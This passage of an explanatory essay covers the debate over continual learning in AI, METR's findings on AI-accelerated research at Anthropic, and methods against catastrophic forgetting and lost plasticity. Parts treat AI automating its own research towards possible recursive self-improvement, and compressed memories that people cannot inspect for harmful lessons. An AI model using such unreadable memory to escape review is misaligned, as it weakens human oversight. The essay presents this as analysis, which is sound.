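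Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote, and his other evidence was indirect. He noted that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, which might be unnecessary if models could learn new subjects from their context windows. He also cited an apparent consensus among mathematicians that language models had not yet come up with useful new concepts. AI has since solved much harder mathematical problems, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

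Byrnes's claim also differs from Patel's. He argues that a data centre full of language models, sealed off for the equivalent of a hundred years, could not invent new fields of science. Most jobs don't require that. An office's own rules and preferences are nearly always made up of familiar concepts, so notes might work there even if Byrnes is right about science. The commenter thought that even automating AI research might not require many new concepts, because so many easy improvements could still be made with existing ones.

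### The case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, complained instead that AI relied too much on human data. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argued that developers were running out of human data good enough to improve a strong model. They expected future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

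Silver and Sutton wanted agents to have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months. They also wanted agents to be scored on the results of their actions. If the assistant's score depends on the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, it can discover a better plan that an expert underrates, which it could never do if the expert scored its advice in advance.

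Their paper was more optimistic than Patel's essay. They believed existing technology was already a strong enough foundation, given the right algorithms, and they saw coding agents that run their programs and observe the results as part of the transition. In a footnote, they also allowed an RL algorithm to adapt by any means, such as updating its weights or adapting in context.

A few months later, Sutton went much further, arguing in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that language models are the wrong place to start. He said they learn what a person would say in a given situation, but not what will happen in the world as a result, and they don't change when something unexpected happens. A system that learns during normal life needs some way to tell whether it was right. In his view, language models lack this because they have no goal, so nothing counts as the right thing to say.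 Patel objected that a model can notice a mistake halfway through a maths problem and try another approach, and that a model trained to win Olympiad medals surely has the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a model could have a goal in mathematics, but said that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the world behaves.

This part of Sutton's case is strongest against a model that has only had pretraining. RL on tasks with real outcomes supplies the goal he says is missing, at least during training, and he and Silver had counted some of that work as progress in their paper. Sutton has a better argument for learning after deployment, the big world hypothesis. The world is so much larger than any agent that nobody can teach the agent everything in advance. It will always have to learn about particular people and their habits as it meets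 them. Sutton says employees become useful because they get to know their own small part of the world. This argument supports the first step of Patel's, and it would still hold for a model with far more knowledge than today's.

Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but that in the history of AI, researchers who started from human knowledge had repeatedly become attached to it and lost to methods that scaled better. By 2026 he had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Javed said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that he had no objection to pretraining, only to learning stopping afterwards. He called the gap algorithmic. He thought developers could not just apply the new algorithms to an existing model, and would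 have to train one from scratch that learned how to learn along the way.

### Progress without a solution

Greenblatt shared Patel's doubt that the AI of 2025 could automate most white-collar work. But he thought something other than on-the-job learning was holding models back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, they couldn't match a person who had three hours for the job, usually because they were bad at carrying out a long task or got confused. If he was right, models should have been able to get much better at paid work without a breakthrough in continual learning.

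In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although no company had announced a solution to continual learning in the meantime.

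The evaluation group METR found similar progress on longer tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks, and estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

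Patel's figure of 25 per cent applied to a world in which progress had stopped, so these results don't refute it. They do count against a broader reading of his essay, in which models could do little more paid work until they could learn on the job. A lack of ability probably explains much of what looked like a lack of learning in 2025, since an employer has less to teach a model that does the work well from the start.

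Both measures leave out most of what Patel was writing about. A freelance client usually hires a stranger for one project and writes the brief accordingly, so freelancing is the white-collar work that depends least on knowing the client. METR's 27-hour tasks have answers that can be checked and last about three and a half working days. Patel's video editor works for six months, or roughly 1,000 hours, and has to improve over that time. A model could complete every project in the Remote Labor Index and still repeat in June a mistake that the same client corrected in January. Benchmarks that score improvement over a series of related tasks come closer to measuring this, but they are also much shorter than a job.

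A good enough model also might not need the six months. It might infer most of Patel's preferences on its first morning by reading every old transcript, email and edited episode. He would then have a useful editor that had learned very little on the job. To check his 2032 forecast, somebody would have to follow an AI and a new human employee through the same job for six months, and compare how much each improved as well as how good each was at the end.

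## Is Agent-2's retraining the continual learning that critics found missing?

Agent-2 gets new weights every day, but this wouldn't turn it into the video editor that Patel wants. OpenBrain practises repeated retraining, whereas Patel was asking for on-the-job learning. The two differ on at least five points:

| | Repeated retraining (Agent-2) | On-the-job learning (Patel's editor) |
|---|---|---|
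| Where the data comes from | Mostly exercises that the previous version attempted | The job itself, and the reactions of people there |
| Who learns | Every copy, through the same new weights | At first, only the copy that did the work |
| Examples needed | Often thousands for each skill | One or a few |
| Who chooses the lessons | The company, through its exercises and graders | The learner and the people it works for |
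| When a lesson takes effect | The next day | The next time the situation comes up |

The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* makes a similar distinction with an example closer to current practice. Anthropic could collect successful Claude Code sessions, add them to its training data and release a new model every month. The post argues that this might produce very powerful coding agents, but not agents that could take over whole jobs. Each release would improve the model's *world model*, its general knowledge of how things work, but not its *world state*, its knowledge of the particular job it is doing, which exists only in the context window. People keep adding to both throughout their lives. The distinction is a little too sharp, because an agent that saves notes carries some of its world state into the next session.

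### Two corrections on a Monday

Suppose an agent edits podcast transcripts. On Monday morning it cuts an off-topic joke, and a human editor puts it back. In the afternoon it cuts a guest's story about a dog. The editor restores that too, and tells the agent that listeners like guests to sound like themselves.

A good human assistant would draw a general lesson from this, and so would an agent that could learn on the job. If a guest later wandered off into an argument about sandwiches, either would leave it in but still cut the "ums" and false starts.

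Under repeated retraining, Monday's work might not go into the training data. If it did, and the company trained on a million examples that night, the two corrections would make up 0.0002 per cent of the batch. Other customers' editors would also have made corrections, and if seven in ten of them wanted digressions cut, the update would push the agent towards cutting them. Tuesday's agent might make fewer mistakes overall and still cut the digression about sandwiches. Giving the two corrections more influence wouldn't solve the problem, because every copy gets the same weights, so a newspaper that wants short interviews would start getting digressions too.

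Retraining has a big advantage over human learning when the lesson is the same for everyone. A human assistant learns mostly from her own experience, but if a thousand copies of Agent-2 struggled with a new file format on Monday, every copy might handle it on Tuesday, even in offices that had never received such a file.

A company could combine the two. The agent could write down the editor's comment, and nightly retraining could make the agent better at applying such notes. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz also mentions training a small set of add-on weights. He doesn't expect tricks like this to change a model radically, but thinks they can teach it the sort of preferences Patel cares about.

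### Kokotajlo's reply to Patel

Kokotajlo agreed with most of Patel's June essay in a comment on its page at Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Besides his 2032 forecast, Patel had given even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and sending off the form. Kokotajlo expected AI to surpass the best human programmers in early 2028, and thought the two tasks required roughly the same level of ability. They seriously disagreed only about flexible learning on the job, which Kokotajlo gave even odds of arriving by the end of 2028.

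Kokotajlo also explained that OpenBrain was supposed to get there in *AI 2027* by adding a round of fine-tuning every week, and later every day, with a growing share of data from real work. He called this a "janky unprincipled solution" for early 2027 and said more elegant and effective methods replace it around the middle of the year. In his reading, Agent-2's daily updates are a crude early stage of what Patel was asking for.

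*AI 2027* itself is much less clear about this, because it describes exercises in far more detail than real work. A reader could easily miss that the plot includes a transition to human-like learning.

In December 2025, a commenter on Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* defended the same gradual path but expected it to take longer than in the scenario. The commenter suggested considering all of a company's agents together instead of a single one. The agents could talk to customers, notice a missing skill, use the equivalent of thousands of engineers to build exercises for it, and train on those exercises. They might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at a job, but 20,000 copies, each collecting data as fast as a person, would have enough in a twentieth of the time.

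The commenter conceded that this wouldn't work for winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The same difficulty comes up in more ordinary work. The Monday example has only one editor, and she won't correct 2,000 transcripts to teach a lesson that a human assistant would learn from two. The agents could learn podcast editing in general faster than any person, but her particular taste would be harder to learn.

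One way around this would be to train agents on thousands of simulated editors with different tastes, and reward them for working out each editor's taste quickly. The retraining would then teach an agent how to learn from two corrections, and the agent could store what it learned in its notes. The commenter hoped that a wide enough range of exercises would produce similar agents, able to work out an unfamiliar situation as they go and take notes. Companies could test the idea by checking whether models trained on more kinds of exercises pick up new tasks faster after deployment.

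### Why teach Excel to a quick learner?

Patel drew the opposite conclusion from all this practice. By December 2025, a supply chain of firms was building exercises to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this work is pointless if a model that learns like a human is close, because that model could pick up Excel at work, and that if no such model is close, neither is AGI. He cited the researcher Beren Millidge, who had moved his forecast slightly later because companies were paying experts billions of dollars to write questions and example answers for particular skills.

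Robotics has the same problem. Patel noted that people need very little training to do useful work with existing robots by remote control, so the hardware is already good enough. Because no AI learns as quickly as a person, companies have to collect data in a thousand homes on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel agreed, but thought it made no sense to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task. In his view, human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for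 each task they do.

However, training exercises could be useful even if AGI is near. If an agent could learn Excel in a week and 100,000 offices each had to teach their own copy, the copies would spend more than 1,900 years in total learning it. Teaching it once is more efficient, however quickly the agent learns. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought people underestimated how much of a job depends on skills specific to one company.

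He also argued that companies can automate AI research without models that make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, so buying exercises in making them shows that the companies expect models to keep generalising badly. But a company could want both, since customers who pay for slides help fund the research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said the companies actually planned to automate AI research first so that they could go faster.

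Patel expected continual learning to progress in stages. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively in 2020 and which was still improving five years later. He thought companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

For this reason, he didn't expect the first company with a working version to leave the others behind. Rivals could try the feature, work out how it was done and soon have something slightly better. The benefits of learning from deployment would also shrink with scale. Each of the first thousand AI consultants might learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely learn anything important that the others hadn't.

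Patel's long-term picture is quite close to Kokotajlo's. Millidge had suggested to him that agents might learn on the job and bring their lessons back to a central model, which would train on them in batches. This is roughly the retraining on real work that Kokotajlo described, except that the agents are also good learners themselves. Their remaining disagreement is about how soon this will happen and whether AI can help invent it.

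### Which has to come first?

Kokotajlo expected automated coding to come first. Algorithmic progress speeds up once AI can do the programming that research requires, and again when AI takes over the rest of the research. A method of flexible learning that seems likely to arrive in 2032 might then arrive within months. The December commenter made a rough estimate that if continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the normal pace, a few years of ordinary progress would leave 5 to 15 years of work, which automated research might finish in 1 to 3. That requires research to go about five times faster.

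Patel found this very implausible, and it reminded him of the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. In his view, the automated researchers would have to find an algorithm that people had sought for most of a century, and do it without a child's basic ability to learn.

In an essay on whether AI needs a new paradigm, Scott Alexander made an argument that would apply even without automated researchers. Companies have little reason to put most of their effort into looking for new methods while scaling existing ones still works. If scaling stopped working, they could all start looking at once. So slow progress on continual learning while companies were focused on scaling is fairly weak evidence of how hard or easy the problem is.

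Much of the dispute depends on whether AI research requires on-the-job learning. Human researchers seem to rely on it, since they remember which experiments failed and get better at guessing what will work. But an AI that can't learn this way could still speed up their work.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what remains:

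- Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.
- The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks. It has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other ways of analysing the data. With other developers' models included, the figure is 1.4.
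- METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

These results count against the strongest version of Patel's view, in which AI has to learn like an employee before it can do much for research. Anthropic had not announced a solution to continual learning, yet its models seem to have sped up the work considerably. Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

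But METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". People still remembered what had failed months earlier and decided what to try next. Patel's claim about full automation could therefore still be right.

The gaps are largest where experience probably matters most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees progress. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced employees get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Claude still did much worse than people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

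METR found a similar weakness when it tested public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider set of tests, some of which required judgement. One task was to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

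This is roughly what one would expect if good judgement comes from years of experience, as Patel thinks. Another, simpler explanation is that RL works best when a program can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. In that case, better graders might improve models' judgement without on-the-job learning.

METR's findings support Kokotajlo's claim that AI can speed up AI research before it learns on the job. They are much weaker evidence for his further claim that faster research will soon produce a better way to learn. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and a company can make progress on those by building exercises faster. Patel would call this more of the same training in advance, and it might not bring human-like learning any closer.

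### How much faster could the discovery come?

A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a larger speed-up in the search for better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so the algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
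2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With no extra compute, progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. The easy improvements run out sooner when research moves faster, so the required labour keeps growing. Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times.

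A tenfold increase is like giving each researcher ten days of working time per calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold increase.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and METR's point about training compute doesn't rule out such an increase. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the usual amount of compute, doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If experiment compute also doubled, twice as much labour would be enough. Allowing for extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

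If Tadepalli is right, automated researchers depend heavily on a supply of chips that they can't speed up much. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still thinks the results rule out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would limit AI research. Progress has already roughly doubled without reaching that limit. But the limit could appear later, and the value of some new algorithms might only be apparent in very large training runs. Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

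The AI Futures Project now expects an AI researcher like Agent-4 in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, but this isn't a forecast of on-the-job learning. Kokotajlo has also allowed that a new learning method could instead come first and make the superhuman programmer possible. He put the chance of a breakthrough of this general kind, such as online learning, at perhaps 8 per cent a year, in a remark that appears in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. At that rate, the chance of at least one such breakthrough in five years is about 34 per cent.

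Patel's date, the end of 2032, is six years after December 2026, while Kokotajlo's, the end of 2028, is two years after it. If Patel's date is right for research at its old pace, research on human-like learning would have to go three times as fast to meet Kokotajlo's. That speedup is at the top of Cotra's range for algorithms in general, and the pace may rise further. But learning on the job may be slower to study than most algorithms, because directly testing whether an agent gets better at a job over six months takes six months. Researchers would need simulated jobs that run much faster, and a way to check whether improvement in the simulation carries over to a real office.

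## How can a deployed agent be updated, and why is constant weight updating hard?

Whether human-like learning arrives in 2028, in 2032 or later, an agent has to keep its lessons somewhere. An agent built on a language model has five places for them, and one of these, the memory bank, comes in two quite different forms:

| Place | What an update can hold | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? |
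|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Facts, skills and habits | Until later training overwrites it | No |
| Context window | Instructions, documents, past attempts | Until the session ends or a summary replaces it | Yes |
| Memory bank (text) | Notes, corrections, records of earlier tasks | Until someone deletes it | Yes |
| Memory bank (vectors) | Documents or experiences compressed into lists of numbers | Until someone deletes it | No |
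| Scaffold | Ways of working, such as when to plan and when to check | Until someone rewrites the code | Yes, as code |
| Tools | New programs and connections to other software | Until someone removes them | Usually |

A memory bank keeps a lesson after the session ends, but the agent has to find and load the right entry to use it. Most memory banks hold text, but a method called Cartridges compresses a document into a fixed-size set of numbers, which the model loads as if it had just read the document. This saves space, but nobody can check the numbers for a harmful lesson the way they could check a written note.

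Changing an agent's scaffold and tools can greatly improve its performance. SICA, an experimental coding agent that edits its own program, went from solving 17 to 53 per cent of a set of real software problems. But a badly written tool can do damage for as long as the agent keeps it, and choosing the right tool gets hard when there are thousands.

A lesson stored in the weights takes up no space in the context window, and the agent doesn't have to look it up. Few companies continually update a deployed model's weights, largely because simple ways of doing it tend to make the model worse at things it could already do. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is an exception.

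### Why new training damages old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting typically occurs when a network trains on task A and then only on task B. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that training on B changes weights that A depends on.

A short formula shows when this happens. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. If a training step of size η follows the gradient of the new loss, the old loss changes by about

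change in old loss ≈ −η × (gradient of old loss · gradient of new loss)

The dot means multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the results. If the total is negative, the gradients conflict and the old loss rises.

Suppose a network has two weights and a step size of 0.1. The gradient of the old loss is (1, 3) and that of the new loss is (2, −1). A gradient step on the new loss lowers the first weight by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.1, which reduces the new loss by about 0.5. The dot product of the two gradients is 1 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1, so the old loss rises by about 0.1. Lowering the first weight reduces both losses, but raising the second increases the old loss by more than the first change reduces it.

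A network that has finished learning task A is at a low point of A's loss, where the gradient is close to zero. The first few steps of training on task B therefore barely raise A's loss. As training moves the weights away from the low point, the slope of A's loss gets steeper, so each further step in that direction raises the loss more.

Training on both tasks at once largely solves the problem. In the example, the two gradients add up to (3, 2), and a step along their sum reduces the old loss by about 0.9 and the new one by 0.4. Mixing old examples into new training is called replay, but the store of old examples has to grow with the number of tasks. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that modern models go through many rounds of training, which makes it hard to find a mixture that preserves the results of every round.

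An agent doesn't have to remember everything, though. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that an agent with limited computing power should aim for the highest average reward over its whole life. By that standard, forgetting something that never comes up again isn't catastrophic. For example, an office agent can safely forget last year's invoice limit, but it still needs to know how to read an invoice.

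### Limiting what an update can change

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a method called elastic weight consolidation, which makes the important weights harder to move. After task A, the training program saves the weights and estimates how much A depends on each of them. During task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after training on task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply performance on A gets worse when that weight moves, and λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights have F values of 10 and 0.1. Moving the first by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.0125. Training on B will therefore mostly change the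 second, less sensitive weight.

The method worked on a series of tasks in which a network had to recognise handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally protected the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly. In a harder test, a network learned ten Atari games in turn, with a total score of 10 for reaching at least human level in all of them. The network learned several games with the method. Without it, the total stayed below 1 because the network never retained the ability to play more than one game at a time.

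Learning a few tasks in a row is much easier than learning an endless series. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty only for two tasks, and that other researchers have questioned whether it is suitable for more. Each new task also adds penalties for changing weights, so after hundreds of updates few weights may still be free to change.

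Lin and colleagues tried changing only a tiny part of the network. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one layer with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses very few. For each new fact, training changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores, which favor slots that the fact uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. A slot's score is its share of the current use multiplied by log(1001 / (n + 1)), where n is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also used that slot. This factor is 4.5 for a slot used in 10 of the batches and 0.01 for one used in 990.

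The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Afterwards, Lin and colleagues tested it on an unrelated set of questions to see what it had forgotten:

| Training method | Fall in score on the unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 89% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of add-on weights (LoRA) | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

This is a big improvement, but 11 per cent is still a lot to lose for 1,000 facts. If each further thousand cut the remaining score by the same percentage, it would have fallen by about 69 per cent after ten thousand. Gentler updates preserved more. The tests also involved facts, which may be easier to confine to a few slots than a skill such as editing. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the memory layers to a pretrained model, so a company wouldn't have to train a new one from scratch. It also reports fast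 learning with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged the model's ability to solve maths problems.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting different parts of the network change at different speeds. It compares an ordinary language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but can't form new lasting memories. The context window changes with every token, while ordinary weights stay fixed, so the paper's design, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at speeds in between. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it and can help restore it.

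In one test, models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context windows. An ordinary model coped with each language separately but lost most of this ability when it learned one after the other. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory kept nearly all of it. But compressing earlier text can make details harder to retrieve. Standard models use attention, which lets them look back at every earlier token. A Hope model without attention found the right item among several in a text of 16,000 tokens 14.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.4 per cent for a standard model. A version that kept attention did about as well as the standard model. The experiments used models with up to 8 billion weights and long texts, which is far from months of office work.

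### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own attempts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, which usually come from people or another model. RL trains it on its own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two by training a model with 3 billion weights to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use tools. RL left the model's scores on older abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new tasks, but only by damaging the old abilities, and the damage was greatest when the new task was mathematics.

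The forgetting depended on how far training had shifted the model's answers on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the shift by the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model gives to answer y, q(y) is the probability after training, and the sum covers all possible answers. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and the original model gives one of them 50 per cent of the time, the other 10 per cent, and a wrong answer 40 per cent. Two kinds of training could both cut the errors to 5 per cent:

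- *Mostly keeping the model's preference.* The good answers end up at 80 and 15 per cent, and the KL divergence is 0.56.
- *Switching to the rarer answer.* They end up at 5 and 90 per cent, and the KL divergence is 1.76.

RL tends to reinforce the model's more common answer, because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the rarer answer if the person who wrote the examples happened to prefer it.

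The KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71 per cent in the language models. The size of the changes to the weights predicted forgetting much less well. Even when adjusted for each weight's importance, as in elastic weight consolidation, it explained only 58 per cent of the variation in the small network.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the penalty for wrong answers doesn't seem to explain why models forget less under RL. When they trained a model only on its own correct answers, generating new ones as it changed, it forgot about as little as with full RL. The benefit therefore appears to come from on-policy data. In the small network, supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL when the examples were the correct answers closest to what the network already did. Nobody yet knows why a larger shift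 does more damage, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

Several methods from 2026 try to get the same benefit from other people's examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), one copy of the model has a demonstration in its context window and acts as the teacher. Another copy attempts the task without the demonstration, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns from the demonstration while training on its own attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model trained with a similar method learned a programming task better, and forgot less, than one trained directly on the teacher's answers. Chan suggests, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that context could also help by letting a model identify which task it is doing and change only the relevant weights.

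### Networks that stop learning

A network that has trained for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, because the network may still do its old tasks well. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image-recognition networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. On early tasks, the networks got up to 88 per cent of test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as or worse than a linear network, one of the simplest kinds.

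Continued training can make an agent worse even when its task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by RL on an unchanging floor. It improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every time. Most of the units in its network had stopped responding to almost any input. An RL agent's behaviour determines what it sees next, so its training data can change even in fixed surroundings.

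Dohare, Sutton and colleagues also looked for remedies. Keeping the weights small helped in many cases. The best method, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random values, so the network always has some fresh units to learn with. Some standard training techniques made the problem worse, including Adam, a widely used way of setting the size of each update.

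Language models can lose plasticity too, at least when they are small. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found it in models with 5 million to 314 million weights, and it appeared earlier in the smaller ones. The largest commercial models have thousands of times as many weights, so they might keep learning for much longer. *FIRE* (2026) found that plasticity loss got worse with longer pretraining, and that resetting all the weights was not a solution for a language model because it erased too much useful knowledge.

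Post-training can have a similar effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When RL Fails after SFT* that a model with too much supervised fine-tuning improves little in later RL, partly because it becomes overconfident about each next token. It then makes nearly identical attempts at a task, which gives RL little to compare. Their remedy restores some of the lost flexibility and keeps most of what the model learned from fine-tuning.

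Fixing either problem makes the other worse, a trade-off that Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) call the stability–plasticity dilemma in *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents*. Penalizing changes to the weights protects old abilities but makes new ones harder to learn, while resetting units does the reverse.

### Which experiences should change the weights?

Even a network that never forgot and never lost plasticity would need a way to identify which experiences it should learn from. In deployment, this is often unclear. A user who writes "thanks" may not have checked the answer, and one who closes the window may be satisfied or may have given up. A program can pass its tests and still have a fault that nobody notices until much later. If the agent trains on everything it did, it will reinforce its mistakes along with its successes.

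Karpathy's complaint that one score has to cover many steps is more serious for long tasks, where the score also arrives late. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to prepare a market report, and the client rejects it three weeks later. If the agent is updated daily, its weights have changed 21 times by then, so the rejection applies to a version that has since been replaced.

Old data of this kind can skew an update. A training program can partly correct for this by giving more weight to attempts that the current version would still make. But small differences in probability compound over a long task. If the current version is 10 per cent less likely than the old one to make each of 100 choices, it is about 38,000 times less likely to make them all. The old attempt is then little evidence of what the current version would do.

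Scoring each step is one way for an agent to learn more from a long task. A second model scores the step based on what happened immediately afterward, such as an error message. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenClaw-RL* that using these scores along with the final result raised success from 0.19 to 0.25 on tasks that used software tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on those that used a graphical interface. The gains are modest, and running the second model takes extra computing power.

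### Learning from users' replies

Wang and colleagues used the same idea to train an agent on ordinary conversations with its users. A judging model uses each user reply to rate the agent's last action as good, bad or neither. If the user also explained what to do differently, as in "you should have checked the file first", the judging model turns this into a short hint. The agent's model then recalculates how likely each word of its original response is with the hint included, and training reinforces the words that the hint made more likely. Updates happen in the background after every 16 examples, so users don't have to wait.

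The users in the main experiment were simulated by another language model. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, with no bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the agent got its first response right in three sessions running, without a reminder:

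| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints together | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Memory systems (Mem0 and Cognee) | 14.5 and 14.9 | 15.1 and 15.1 |

With a single user, changing the weights was no faster than storing memories. The advantage came from sharing a model, which was easy with these three users because they gave the agent different kinds of work. Two podcast editors with opposite tastes would be a harder test. The agent also needed ten or fifteen sessions to learn preferences that a person could understand from one sentence. Still, it learned them from normal use, without anyone building a training exercise for each one.

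The updates could easily become unstable. A hint sometimes changed the model's probabilities so sharply that a single example might have had a very large effect. Wang and colleagues therefore capped the change for each token and chose hints that kept the new response close to what the model might have said anyway. In one experiment without the cap, responses grew until half of them reached the length limit, compared with a fifth when the cap was used. *HindSearch* (2026) applies similar hints to agents that search for information, but only after failed attempts and only to the search actions.

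Some methods use no outside feedback. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes one in which a model answers a question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. This works only if that answer is usually right.

### Letting a model write its own lessons

New information also has to be in a form that the model can learn from. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compare this to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. Their system, SEAL, trains a model to write its own study material in four steps:

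1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", for example a list of things that follow from it.
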